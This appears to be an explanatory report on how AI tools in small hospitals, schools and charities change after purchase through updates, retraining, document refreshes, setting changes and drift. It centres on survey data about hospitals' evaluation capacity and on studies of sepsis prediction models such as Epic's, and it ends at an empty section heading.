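# Self-updating AI in clinics, schools and charities that cannot evaluate it

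## How AI tools change after purchase, and which organizations can check them

A self-updating AI pipeline is an AI tool whose model, settings or source documents change after deployment without a new decision by the organization using it. Small organizations mostly get these tools as features of software they already rent, such as a risk score in a clinic's electronic health record (EHR) software or a chatbot in a school's learning platform. The buyer usually examines the tool once, before signing, but the supplier can keep changing it for as long as the subscription runs. To notice when a change makes the tool worse, an organization needs evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, data and time to test whether the tool works on its own cases. Many small organizations have little of it.

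Three invented but ordinary cases illustrate the problem. A rural clinic uses a score in its EHR to decide which patients a nurse should phone after a hospital stay. The vendor replaces the score during a weekend upgrade, and on Monday the call list is a third shorter. A high school pays for a chatbot that comments on students' essays. The vendor switches to a newer language model in the middle of term, and the comments become kinder and less specific. A housing charity has an assistant that answers tenants' questions from a collection of official guidance. One night the supplier refreshes the collection, which now includes an obsolete page on eviction notices, and the assistant starts giving tenants the wrong deadline. Nobody at the three organizations approved these changes, and nothing broke in a way that would make staff call the help desk.

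### Five kinds of change

People tend to describe five different events as the AI "updating itself", and a test that detects one can miss another. For instance, rerunning an old case can reveal a new version of the model, but it can't detect a change in the patients if the software has stayed the same.

That last situation differs from the others because it involves no update. A predictive model is a formula fitted to past records. If a neighboring practice closes and its older patients register at the clinic, or if doctors start ordering a blood test for everyone instead of only for the very ill, the formula still gives the same output for the same input, but that output may fit the clinic's current patients less well. Researchers call this drift, and a model that is never updated is fully exposed to it.

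A vendor can also install a new version with a different model, which may use different inputs. This happened to the clinic's call list and the school's chatbot. The vendor presumably releases a version because it does better on average across several hundred customer sites, but it can still do worse at any one of them.

Retraining keeps the model's design but fits it again on newer data, so the same patient may get a different score. The vendor may retrain the model once for all customers or adjust it on one site's historical records, which is called local fine-tuning. An engineer may review the results before release, or the whole process may run on a schedule. To users, a retrained model looks much like a new version, but if something goes wrong after retraining, the new data are the obvious place to look first.

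In a tool like the housing charity's assistant, the documents can change while the model stays the same. Such tools use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the results to a language model, which uses them to answer. Updating the collection can change an answer overnight, and the vendor can still truthfully say that the model hasn't changed since last year.

Finally, a tool can change because someone changes a setting. In hospitals, the most important setting is probably the alert threshold, the score above which a tool raises an alert. Changing it may double or halve the number of alerts nurses get, even though the model and its scores stay the same. An administrator at the vendor or at a parent hospital group may need only a minute to do this. Alerts can also change because nobody adjusts the threshold after an update. If a new version spreads its scores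 over a different range, an old threshold of 6 no longer picks out the same patients.

All of these events can happen to a model that does not learn from each patient, and models that do are rare in medicine. Most medical AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized is locked between controlled updates, so the same input gives the same output until the manufacturer releases the next version. Manufacturers can also specify certain modifications in advance, along with the methods for validating them, in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *From scanner to scalpel*, a paper on AI in radiology and image-guided neurosurgery, covers these plans and also identifies a weakness on the buyer's side. It reports that in many health systems, key decisions about validation, safety and oversight fall to the individual organization. The quality of those decisions therefore depends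 heavily on what the organization is able to do.

### What "worse" means in numbers

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a hospital and 33 of them have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital's sepsis tool raises an alert for 100 patients, 18 of whom have sepsis. (The alert counts are made up.) The tool's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 18 out of 33, or 55%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 18 out of 100, or 18%. The tool misses 15 septic patients and sends staff to 82 people who do not have sepsis. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is nearly useless for a condition this uncommon, because a tool that never raised an alert would be right about 967 of the 1,000 patients.

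Now someone lowers the alert threshold, and the tool flags 250 patients, 25 of whom have sepsis. Sensitivity rises to 76% and PPV falls to 10%. The staff catch seven more cases but also get 143 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many alerts the nurses can answer before they stop taking them seriously, which can't be determined from statistics about the model alone.

A third measure, AUROC, does not depend on the alert threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. With 33 septic patients and 967 others, there are 33 × 967 = 31,911 possible pairs. If the septic patient has the higher score in 26,167 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.82. It stays at 0.82 whether the ward gets 100 alerts or 250. If a vendor reports that the AUROC held steady after an update, the customer still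 doesn't know whether the alert load changed.

PPV also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. If the same tool is used at its original threshold where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, and it flags the same fractions of septic and non-septic patients as before, it will raise about 89 alerts per 1,000 patients, of which five or six will be correct. The PPV drops from 18% to 6%, even though the model is identical. This is why buying a model that another organization developed on its own patients is a concern.

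The example also shows that 33 cases are too few for a small site to measure a tool's sensitivity precisely. If a hospital found that the tool had produced alerts for 18 of its 33 septic patients, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's sensitivity would run from about 38% to 70%. An update that cut sensitivity from 55% to 45% would be serious, but a hospital of this size might need years of its own data to be sure the drop had happened.

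### Which hospitals test their models

The best evidence on capacity to check AI tools comes from American hospitals, because their trade body, the American Hospital Association, asks them about it in a yearly survey on information technology. The association sends the survey to every hospital's chief executive, and the person who knows most about health IT, typically the chief information officer, fills it in. Among non-federal acute care hospitals, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. ASTP, the federal health-technology office that funds the survey, weights the answers to adjust for differences between hospitals that respond and those that don't.

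Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published one of the first national analyses of these answers in the journal *Health Affairs*. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that the analysis covered 2,425 hospitals in 2023 and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those users, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, which here means that a model makes more mistakes with some groups of patients than with others. About 79% of users had models from their EHR vendor. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports from the same study that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test on local data. It also reports that hospitals most often tested models that predicted inpatient risks, and less often tested those used for outpatient follow-up or billing.

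ASTP puts adoption at 66% in the same 2023 survey and 71% in 2024. The 61% and 44% figures seem to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models, since ASTP's 2023 figures for that group are 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. Including hospitals that tested only a few models raises the 2023 figures to 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. By 2024, the share of hospitals using models that tested all or most of them had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. That year, 79% of hospitals using models evaluated or monitored at least a few of them after installation, and 58% did so for all or most.

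Hospitals vary widely around the national average, though. The table gives ASTP's 2024 figures by type of hospital. The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI, and they appear to follow the stricter count. A critical access hospital has fewer than 25 beds and is at least 35 miles from the next hospital.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tests accuracy | Tests for bias | Evaluates or monitors after installation |
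|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Whether a hospital is independent or belongs to a system makes the largest difference, and the gap in accuracy testing is widening. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

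But hospitals that test less also adopt less, which partly offsets the difference in exposure. Multiplying the columns implies that about 22% of all independent hospitals were running predictive models in 2024 without reporting that they had tested most of them for accuracy, compared with about 21% of system members. The figures for rural and urban hospitals are roughly 22% and 20%. This is a rough calculation that counts hospitals, not patients or models, but it suggests that low adoption has so far kept small hospitals from being much more exposed to unchecked predictive models than large ones. They will lose that protection if their adoption catches up.

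Rural hospitals may also lag in adopting machine learning mainly because so many of them are small, independent and use a less common EHR. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pooled the 2023 and 2024 surveys and found that 84% of metropolitan hospitals used machine learning in their EHR, compared with 61% of other hospitals. The gap of more than 22 points shrank to about 4 when they compared hospitals of similar size, ownership, EHR vendor and system membership. System membership on its own was associated with a 27-point increase in adoption, and a contract with a leading EHR vendor with a 21-point increase.

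Mercy Hospital, a rural hospital in Ada, Oklahoma, has access to data scientists because it belongs to a large system. Its chief medical officer says in Oklahoma State University's *Closing the AI divide* (2026) that Mercy works with them to vet AI before, during and after implementation. An independent hospital would have to hire its own data scientists or go without. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) reports that many rural hospitals lack the patient volume, expertise and money to adapt outside models or maintain them over time. Brown and Davis's literature review, *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (2026), likewise found that thin and poor-quality data make the evaluation of predictive models less robust in rural settings. Hiring a statistician would not solve that problem, because there would still be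 only 33 septic patients to study.

More AI tools are coming, partly through the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program. Zionts and Tahir (2026), in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, expect the program to bring a large number of them to rural America.

### How much a reported evaluation is worth

Hospitals reported all of these figures themselves, and there are reasons to think the figures overstate how much evaluation takes place. The survey question concerns the share of models "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", with sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy measures. (Specificity is the share of non-cases that a tool correctly leaves unflagged.) The association sets no minimum number of cases, so a nurse manager's tally of last month's alerts could count as an evaluation, just as a formal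 study would. Because the question includes "or health system", a 20-bed hospital could also count a model that its parent group tested, perhaps mostly on patients at a big city hospital. This may explain some of the gap between hospitals that belong to a system and those that don't.

These surveys don't show how many hospitals check a model again when the vendor changes it. A hospital that tested a model thoroughly in 2021 and has since received four new versions can truthfully report that it has evaluated the model. The item on post-implementation evaluation or monitoring comes closer to measuring repeat checks, but it does not separate a one-off review from one repeated after each update. The true share of hospitals that repeat their checks could be far below 58%.

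In 2024, 15% of hospitals with predictive AI did not know whether anyone had evaluated its accuracy, 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated it for bias, and 18% did not know whether anyone had evaluated or monitored it after installation. Since 82% reported testing at least a few models for accuracy, only about 3% can have answered "none", so most hospitals that do not test for accuracy seem not to know it. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. The jump may partly reflect how people filled in the form, but a hospital that cannot name a model's developer is poorly placed to ask what changed in it.

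Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that never replied were smaller, more rural and less likely to belong to a system than the respondents. Weighting corrects for those measured traits, but it cannot correct for unmeasured ones, such as having no one on staff with the time to answer a long questionnaire about IT. A hospital that short of staff time is probably not running model evaluations either.

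### Generative AI has outrun the figures

The newest national data come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analyzed responses from 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025. By then 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, 69% used predictive AI, and 77% used generative AI, the kind that produces text, up from 32% a year earlier. The 69% figure does not show a decline in predictive AI from the earlier 71%, because the 2025 figure also includes tools outside the EHR and counts "don't know" as not using. The most common use of AI, at 73% of hospitals, was ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note.

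They found that critical access hospitals were about 8 percentage points less likely than comparable hospitals to use predictive AI, but that the difference for generative AI was small and statistically insignificant. The slower adoption that kept untested predictive models out of many small hospitals is therefore much less pronounced for generative tools. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 74% had models from their EHR developer, whereas among those using generative AI, 85% had tools from third parties and 61% had tools from their EHR developer. A small hospital may now have several vendors updating its AI tools on different schedules.

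It is unclear what hospitals do to test these tools. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) included a question on local evaluation of generative AI, but its example of accuracy was "usefulness of generated text", a looser standard than sensitivity. Richwine and colleagues report no results from that question, and no national figures on evaluation for 2025 appear to be out yet. The American Hospital Association (2026) has added a question to its next survey on whether hospitals routinely use an early-detection algorithm for sepsis, so a count of hospitals that rely on such alerts should follow.

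### Schools, charities and small practices

Outside hospitals, surveys instead measure whether an organization has an AI policy and how many technical staff it employs. The fullest source for US schools is *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026) from CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, which collected 607 responses between January and March 2026. The share of districts with AI guidelines rose from 57% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. The most common form is an acceptable use policy, which tells students and staff what they may do with a chatbot. Such a policy contains little about whether the chatbot works well, or whether it still works as well as it did at the start of the school year.

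Of school districts with fewer than 1,750 students, 78% have between one and three full-time IT positions, and a majority of those with up to 6,000 students have six or fewer. These staff look after the network, the laptops and the accounts. Across all districts surveyed, 65% reported too few staff for cybersecurity, which districts rank as their top priority, and 58% reported too few to support the technology used in teaching. Districts this short of staff probably can't spare an afternoon to test an updated chatbot by rerunning old essays through it.

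Districts screen products before adopting them. About 56% require vendors to supply information on product safety, though fewer ask for evidence on design or usability, and 86% have a process for approving free tools, most often an IT review. Only 24% review all license renewals at the school level. This is roughly the closest these approval figures come to showing a second check, and renewal dates aren't tied to when the model changes. Some of these tools serve important purposes. For example, 38% of districts use AI to monitor student safety, where a change in the alert threshold affects which children come to an adult's attention.

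Teacher training is an incomplete sign that schools are ready to check AI tools. According to Education Week (2025), the research organization RAND found that 48% of districts had trained teachers in using AI by the fall of 2024, up from 23% a year before. eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026) summarizes later RAND data showing that AI use among students and educators grew by more than 15 percentage points within one to two years, while training and policy trailed behind. A trained teacher may well spot a bad answer, but noticing that answers have become slightly worse on average since the last update takes records that few teachers keep. Neither CoSN's questions on AI nor RAND's training figures measure how many districts test a tool on their own students' work, so there is no school counterpart to the hospitals' 61%.

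The usual figures on AI use in small medical practices count individual doctors. Oklahoma State University, citing the American Medical Association, reports that AI use among physicians rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. These figures count a physician in a two-doctor office the same as one in a large hospital group, and they don't cover testing. The hospital survey doesn't include small practices. Among independent hospitals that use predictive AI, 41% test most of it for accuracy. The share among small practices is probably lower, since these hospitals have someone in charge of IT, but this is an inference.

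It is even harder to tell which charities can check AI tools. There seems to be no national survey, comparable to the hospital series, of whether charities test these tools on their own cases or have anyone who could.

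## How an unchanged sepsis model loses accuracy

Every 15 or 20 minutes, a sepsis model calculates a score from the data that staff and bedside monitors put in a patient's record. If the score reaches the alert threshold, a nurse or doctor gets a message. Much of the published evidence concerns the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the electronic health record vendor Epic Systems released in 2018.

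Epic fitted this model to pooled records from three health care organizations. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 40 inputs, including age, vital signs, lab results, chronic diagnoses and medication orders. The model is a penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. "Penalized" means that the fitting procedure keeps the weights small, so that chance patterns in the training records count for less. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

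*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that the weights in this version are static. The model can still perform badly for two reasons, both commonly called drift. One is poor local fit, where the model suits a hospital's patients poorly from the day it goes live. The other is decay, where it works well at first and then gets worse as the hospital changes.

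Telling poor fit from decay takes at least two measurements at the same site, some years apart. A single validation isn't enough, however many patients it covers, because a model with low accuracy in its third year may have been just as inaccurate in its first. A buyer can detect poor fit by testing the model before purchase, but would need to test it repeatedly to detect decay.

### Poor fit from the first day

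The best-known evidence of poor fit comes from Michigan. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) looked back at 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 septic patients (67%). It caught the other 843, so only 12% of its alerts were correct, and staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the 843 had received timely antibiotics anyway, leaving 183 whom an alert might have helped.

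Epic disputed the study. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold and left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before going live. Epic also said that in real use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range and was the one Michigan used. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than 67% of cases, and its AUROC could not have improved. Finding the 183 patients took 6,971 alerts, or about 38 per patient.

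Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

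Patients may meet the clinical criteria for sepsis hours after clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centers read vignettes of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. An alert 3 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3 would therefore count as an early prediction, even though these clinicians would, on average, have started antibiotics 4 hours before the alert.

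Dating sepsis by doctors' actions can also make a model look better than it is. The Epic model takes antibiotic orders as inputs, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the size of this effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations between 2018 and 2020. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had begun to act.

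| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before sepsis criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance when judged only on scores that could have given clinicians new information. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one of those orders before the patient met the criteria.

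Part of the drop occurs because a record contains less information early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 lab and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If sparse early records affected both models equally, they account for roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop between the last two rows, and the Epic model's reliance on doctors' behavior accounts for the rest.

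This is a practical problem for any hospital that wants to check its own alerts. The easiest method is to compare last year's alerts with the final diagnoses, which gives the figures in the top row. A quality manager would learn almost nothing from these figures about whether the alerts were useful, even though an AUROC of 0.87 and a sensitivity of 79% look good.

### The same formula at other hospitals

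In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the old model silently alongside its replacement at four large health systems between 2023 and 2025. The old model's AUROC varied widely, from 0.65 at one system to 0.84 at another. When they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 7% and 14% of alerts were correct.

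Michigan was one of the four, so its AUROC in this later study must have been at least 0.65, compared with 0.63 in 2018–2019. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the model had decayed at Michigan, where it seems to have fitted poorly all along.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to mid-2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. The researchers suggested that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases, which could include small hospitals that transfer their sickest patients elsewhere.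 But sepsis is also rarer at such hospitals, which lowers PPV even when the model ranks patients by risk well. The nine hospitals also belonged to a network, so the findings may not apply to independent hospitals.

How well a model fits its patients can also differ between wards. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) examined which measurements were associated with sepsis in nine services of a single hospital. The association was statistically significant for 95% of the measurements in the emergency department but only 38% in intensive care. Only lactate was significant in all nine services. Differences in patient numbers could explain some of that gap, since a smaller service will produce fewer significant results. Still, common markers such as white blood cell count did not separate septic from non-septic patients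 in some services, so a formula that gives white cell count one fixed weight can't be right for all of them.

The broadest summary is *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which covers outside tests of Epic's predictive tools up to August 2025. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the review pooled 22 studies from 34 sites and found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. Results varied widely between studies, so the mean is a poor predictor of the model's accuracy at any particular hospital.

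Epic replied that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models, which is a fair point about all the results above. In 2022 the company released a second version that it fine-tunes on each site's data, and this version performed better than the first at all four systems in the 2026 study. But more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, by Epic's own count.

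### How a model that fitted can decay

A clerical change can be enough to make a model less accurate. In October 2015, American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes they use to record diagnoses. I50.9 replaced 428.0, a common code for heart failure. A model fitted to older records has a weight for 428.0 but none for I50.9, so it scores a patient with the new code as if the patient had no heart failure. The software displays no error message, because a missing diagnosis is a normal input.

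Yang and colleagues, a team from MIT and the health news site STAT, tried to measure this loss of accuracy. They had no access to Epic's model, so they built replicas from its published list of inputs, using the records of about 50,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They trained the replicas on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later ones. One replica was a recurrent neural network, a type of model that reads a patient's measurements in sequence. Its AUROC fell from 0.729 in 2008–2010 to 0.723 in 2011–2013, 0.578 in 2014–2016 and 0.525 in 2017–2019, which is close to chance.

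Yang and colleagues then removed the nine diagnoses that depended on the codes and trained the network again. This time its score fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. The codes had added very little to the score. When they trained and tested the network on all years mixed together, it scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them.

Epic's real model was a logistic regression, so we should not assume it collapsed in the same way. The team's logistic regression replica declined much less, from 0.706 to 0.626, and the drop was the same 0.08 when they left the codes out. Something other than the codes must have caused the decline, possibly a change in medical habits. Over the decade, doctors took fewer samples for microbiology in the first ten hours of an intensive care stay, and the average onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours after admission to 12. These changes are connected because the definition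 of sepsis depends partly on when a doctor orders a culture. If doctors order cultures later, sepsis officially begins later, and a model fitted to the old timing is predicting a slightly different event.

Replicas that used only age and six vital signs, as a rival product did, lost less accuracy. The neural network lost 0.016 and the logistic regression 0.047. This is probably because a heart rate of 120 means the same thing in 2019 as in 2008, whereas a diagnosis code or a culture order depends on how the hospital's staff worked at the time.

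Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, found a similar drop in AUROC for sepsis, of up to 0.090. They used the same Boston database, so this is not independent confirmation. Of the four predictions they tested, sepsis lost the most accuracy, while death and the need for a ventilator were less affected, so one tool in a hospital's software can become less accurate while another remains reliable. Among 100 people admitted to intensive care, about 11 would develop sepsis, and the outdated model would miss one more of them than it had when it was new, which nobody on a ward would notice without keeping count.

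An unchanged model can also lose accuracy suddenly. In the spring of 2020, nurses at Michigan complained about too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off within about four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the Epic model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.

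Hospitals had cancelled planned operations in the meantime, so they had 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were sicker. The drop in patients alone doesn't explain the jump. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from about 14% of the remaining patients, and the number of alerts actually rose to 1,363 a day. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so these counts don't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong. The changes also varied more among small hospitals than among large ones. But the nurses had noticed the problem without statistics, and a weekly count of alerts would have confirmed it.

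### Why ranking can hold while probabilities go wrong

A sepsis model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match the actual risks. For example, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk of sepsis develop it. A model can lose calibration without a change in its AUROC, which depends only on the order in which it ranks patients. This loss can affect alerts because they depend on the score itself.

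Suppose the sepsis model is a logistic regression. For each patient, it calculates a total, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ, where the x's are the inputs and the b's are the weights, and converts it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the hospital starts recording more observations and this adds 0.69 to every patient's total, the order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same. But adding 0.69 to z doubles the odds, so a patient at 4% moves to 7.7% and one at 20% moves to 33%. If the alert threshold is 6%, the first patient now sets off an alert but didn't before.

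The model can also start to overstate patients' risk while still ranking the highest-risk patients first, even if its scores don't change. If doctors begin to treat infections earlier, for example, perhaps only 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% will develop sepsis.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury that were trained on older records and followed from 2018 to 2021 at a community hospital in Nürtingen, Germany. The sepsis model's AUROC barely changed, from 0.963 to 0.956, and the sepsis rate was about 1.7% of patients in both the first and last years. Yet the share of patients who would have set off an alert rose every year, from 11.9% to 17.2%. For every 1,000 patients, that is 172 alerts instead of 119 for about 17 cases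 of sepsis. Even if the model had caught every case, its PPV would have fallen from about one in seven to one in ten.

The increase began before the pandemic, and the researchers thought it probably came from longer, fuller patient records. But records also grew at the second hospital, a heart and diabetes center, where the alert rate stayed near 12.8% and the AUROC rose slightly. One company had built both hospitals' models with the same automated method. If it had monitored only the heart center, it would have missed the changes in Nürtingen.

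Cabanillas Silva and colleagues weighed the benefit of each case found against the harm of each false alarm and concluded that the models had remained just as useful. This method does not account for nurses who get so many alerts that they stop reading them. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, the company behind the models. The researchers scored patients at the end of the stay because the hospitals' diagnosis codes did not record when sepsis began. They had removed inputs that tend to follow a doctor's suspicion, but AUROCs above 0.95 from end-of-stay scoring are a poor guide to how early the alerts would come.

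Ranking and calibration can also decline together, at different speeds. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) followed an unchanged model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. Between 2019 and 2024, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799 and its calibration error almost quadrupled, from 2.73 to 10.6. After 2022, it increasingly underestimated admissions among the children it rated as higher risk. A hospital that used the predictions to plan beds would have planned too few, even though the model still ranked the children fairly well.

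Some unchanged models barely lose accuracy. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a tool that predicts blood culture results. Neither its ranking nor its calibration got detectably worse from October 2021 to September 2022, even though the hospital revised its COVID-19 rules almost every month and the patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the tool's training data. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* reports that a British model for emergency admissions was stable until the pandemic, then lost a small but statistically significant amount of accuracy. Replacing models on a fixed schedule could therefore mean giving up some that still work.

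### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch is the strongest example of a sepsis model that kept working in a new place. Researchers at Duke University in North Carolina trained this recurrent neural network on patients from October 2014 to December 2015. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.943 on Duke patients from 2018, compared with 0.882 on patients from the training period. Duke has used the model since November 2018.

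In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) then ran the model on 205,005 visits to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, in 2020 and 2021. The training data came from another state and were at least four years old by then, and the study period included the pandemic. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at every site. This is good evidence that a model does not inevitably fit a new site poorly or lose accuracy over time.

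Readers can easily make too much of the difference between this result and Epic's 0.63. Summa's figure covers adults who came to an emergency department and stayed at least an hour, many of whom presumably had injuries or minor complaints that are easy to distinguish from sepsis. The Michigan study covered patients already ill enough to be admitted to hospital, who are harder to rank by risk. Summa's definition of sepsis also required a blood culture order. Valan and colleagues discarded scores from after the onset of sepsis, but not those from after a doctor first suspected it. The Epic model's performance fell to chance when scores from after that first suspicion were excluded.

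"Community health system" may also suggest something smaller than Summa, which has 1,300 beds. The closest the study comes to small sites is two standalone emergency departments, and the preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives results for each. The one in Green had the highest AUROC of the four sites, 0.960. But when the researchers set each site's threshold so that 20% of alerts were correct (a PPV of 20%), the model caught only 27% of septic patients at Green, compared with 76% at the main hospital in Akron. Sepsis was probably rarer at Green, so even a few false alarms outnumbered the true ones and the threshold had to be very high. With a PPV of 16%, the model would have caught 60% of septic patients there. A small site like Green would therefore have missed most of its cases if it had copied the main hospital's PPV target.

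A small site would also want to know how many alerts to expect, but at a PPV of 20%, the preprint reports 7 alerts a day for the Akron emergency department in one passage and 29 in another. The study was retrospective, so no nurse received these alerts. The researchers recommend choosing the threshold through a silent trial, in which clinicians review the alerts before anyone acts on them. Most of the team came from Duke or Cohere Med, a California company, so the study is not evidence that a small hospital could run such a trial with its own staff.

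## How electronic health record vendors update models in use

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, four years after the first. Each customer had to decide whether to install it. Those that did could fine-tune it on local records and had to choose an alert threshold before switching their alerts to the new model. Nearly three years after the release, about half of the organizations using an Epic sepsis model were still on the first version. Upgrades to other parts of a hospital's record software can also break an alert that nobody meant to change.

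### From release to the first alert

The second version adds up the results of many small decision trees, whereas the first used a weighted sum of the inputs. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, and corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic started with 900 candidate variables and that the finished model uses 66 inputs. Epic also trained it to predict cases that meet Sepsis-3, the clinical definition, instead of cases identified from billing codes.

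The next step can take a lot of work, as it did at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic fixed the model's design, its inputs and the settings that control training. The group's team then matched each input to the right item in the local records and trained the model on about 250,000 adult encounters from the first five months of 2023. An encounter is one visit, including an emergency visit that ends with the patient going home. From March to August 2024, the model ran at nine hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians.

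Two of the nine were critical access hospitals, and together they had 11,215 encounters in those five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need about 20 years to collect 250,000 encounters. A much smaller training set may be good enough, but a hospital that size will probably depend on a parent group's data or use the model as Epic delivers it.

The four health systems in the largest outside test switched to the new version between August 2023 and November 2024, nine months to two years after its release. All four had been using the first version to trigger alerts. They changed only the model and kept the same routine for responding to alerts.

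### Old and new versions on the same patients

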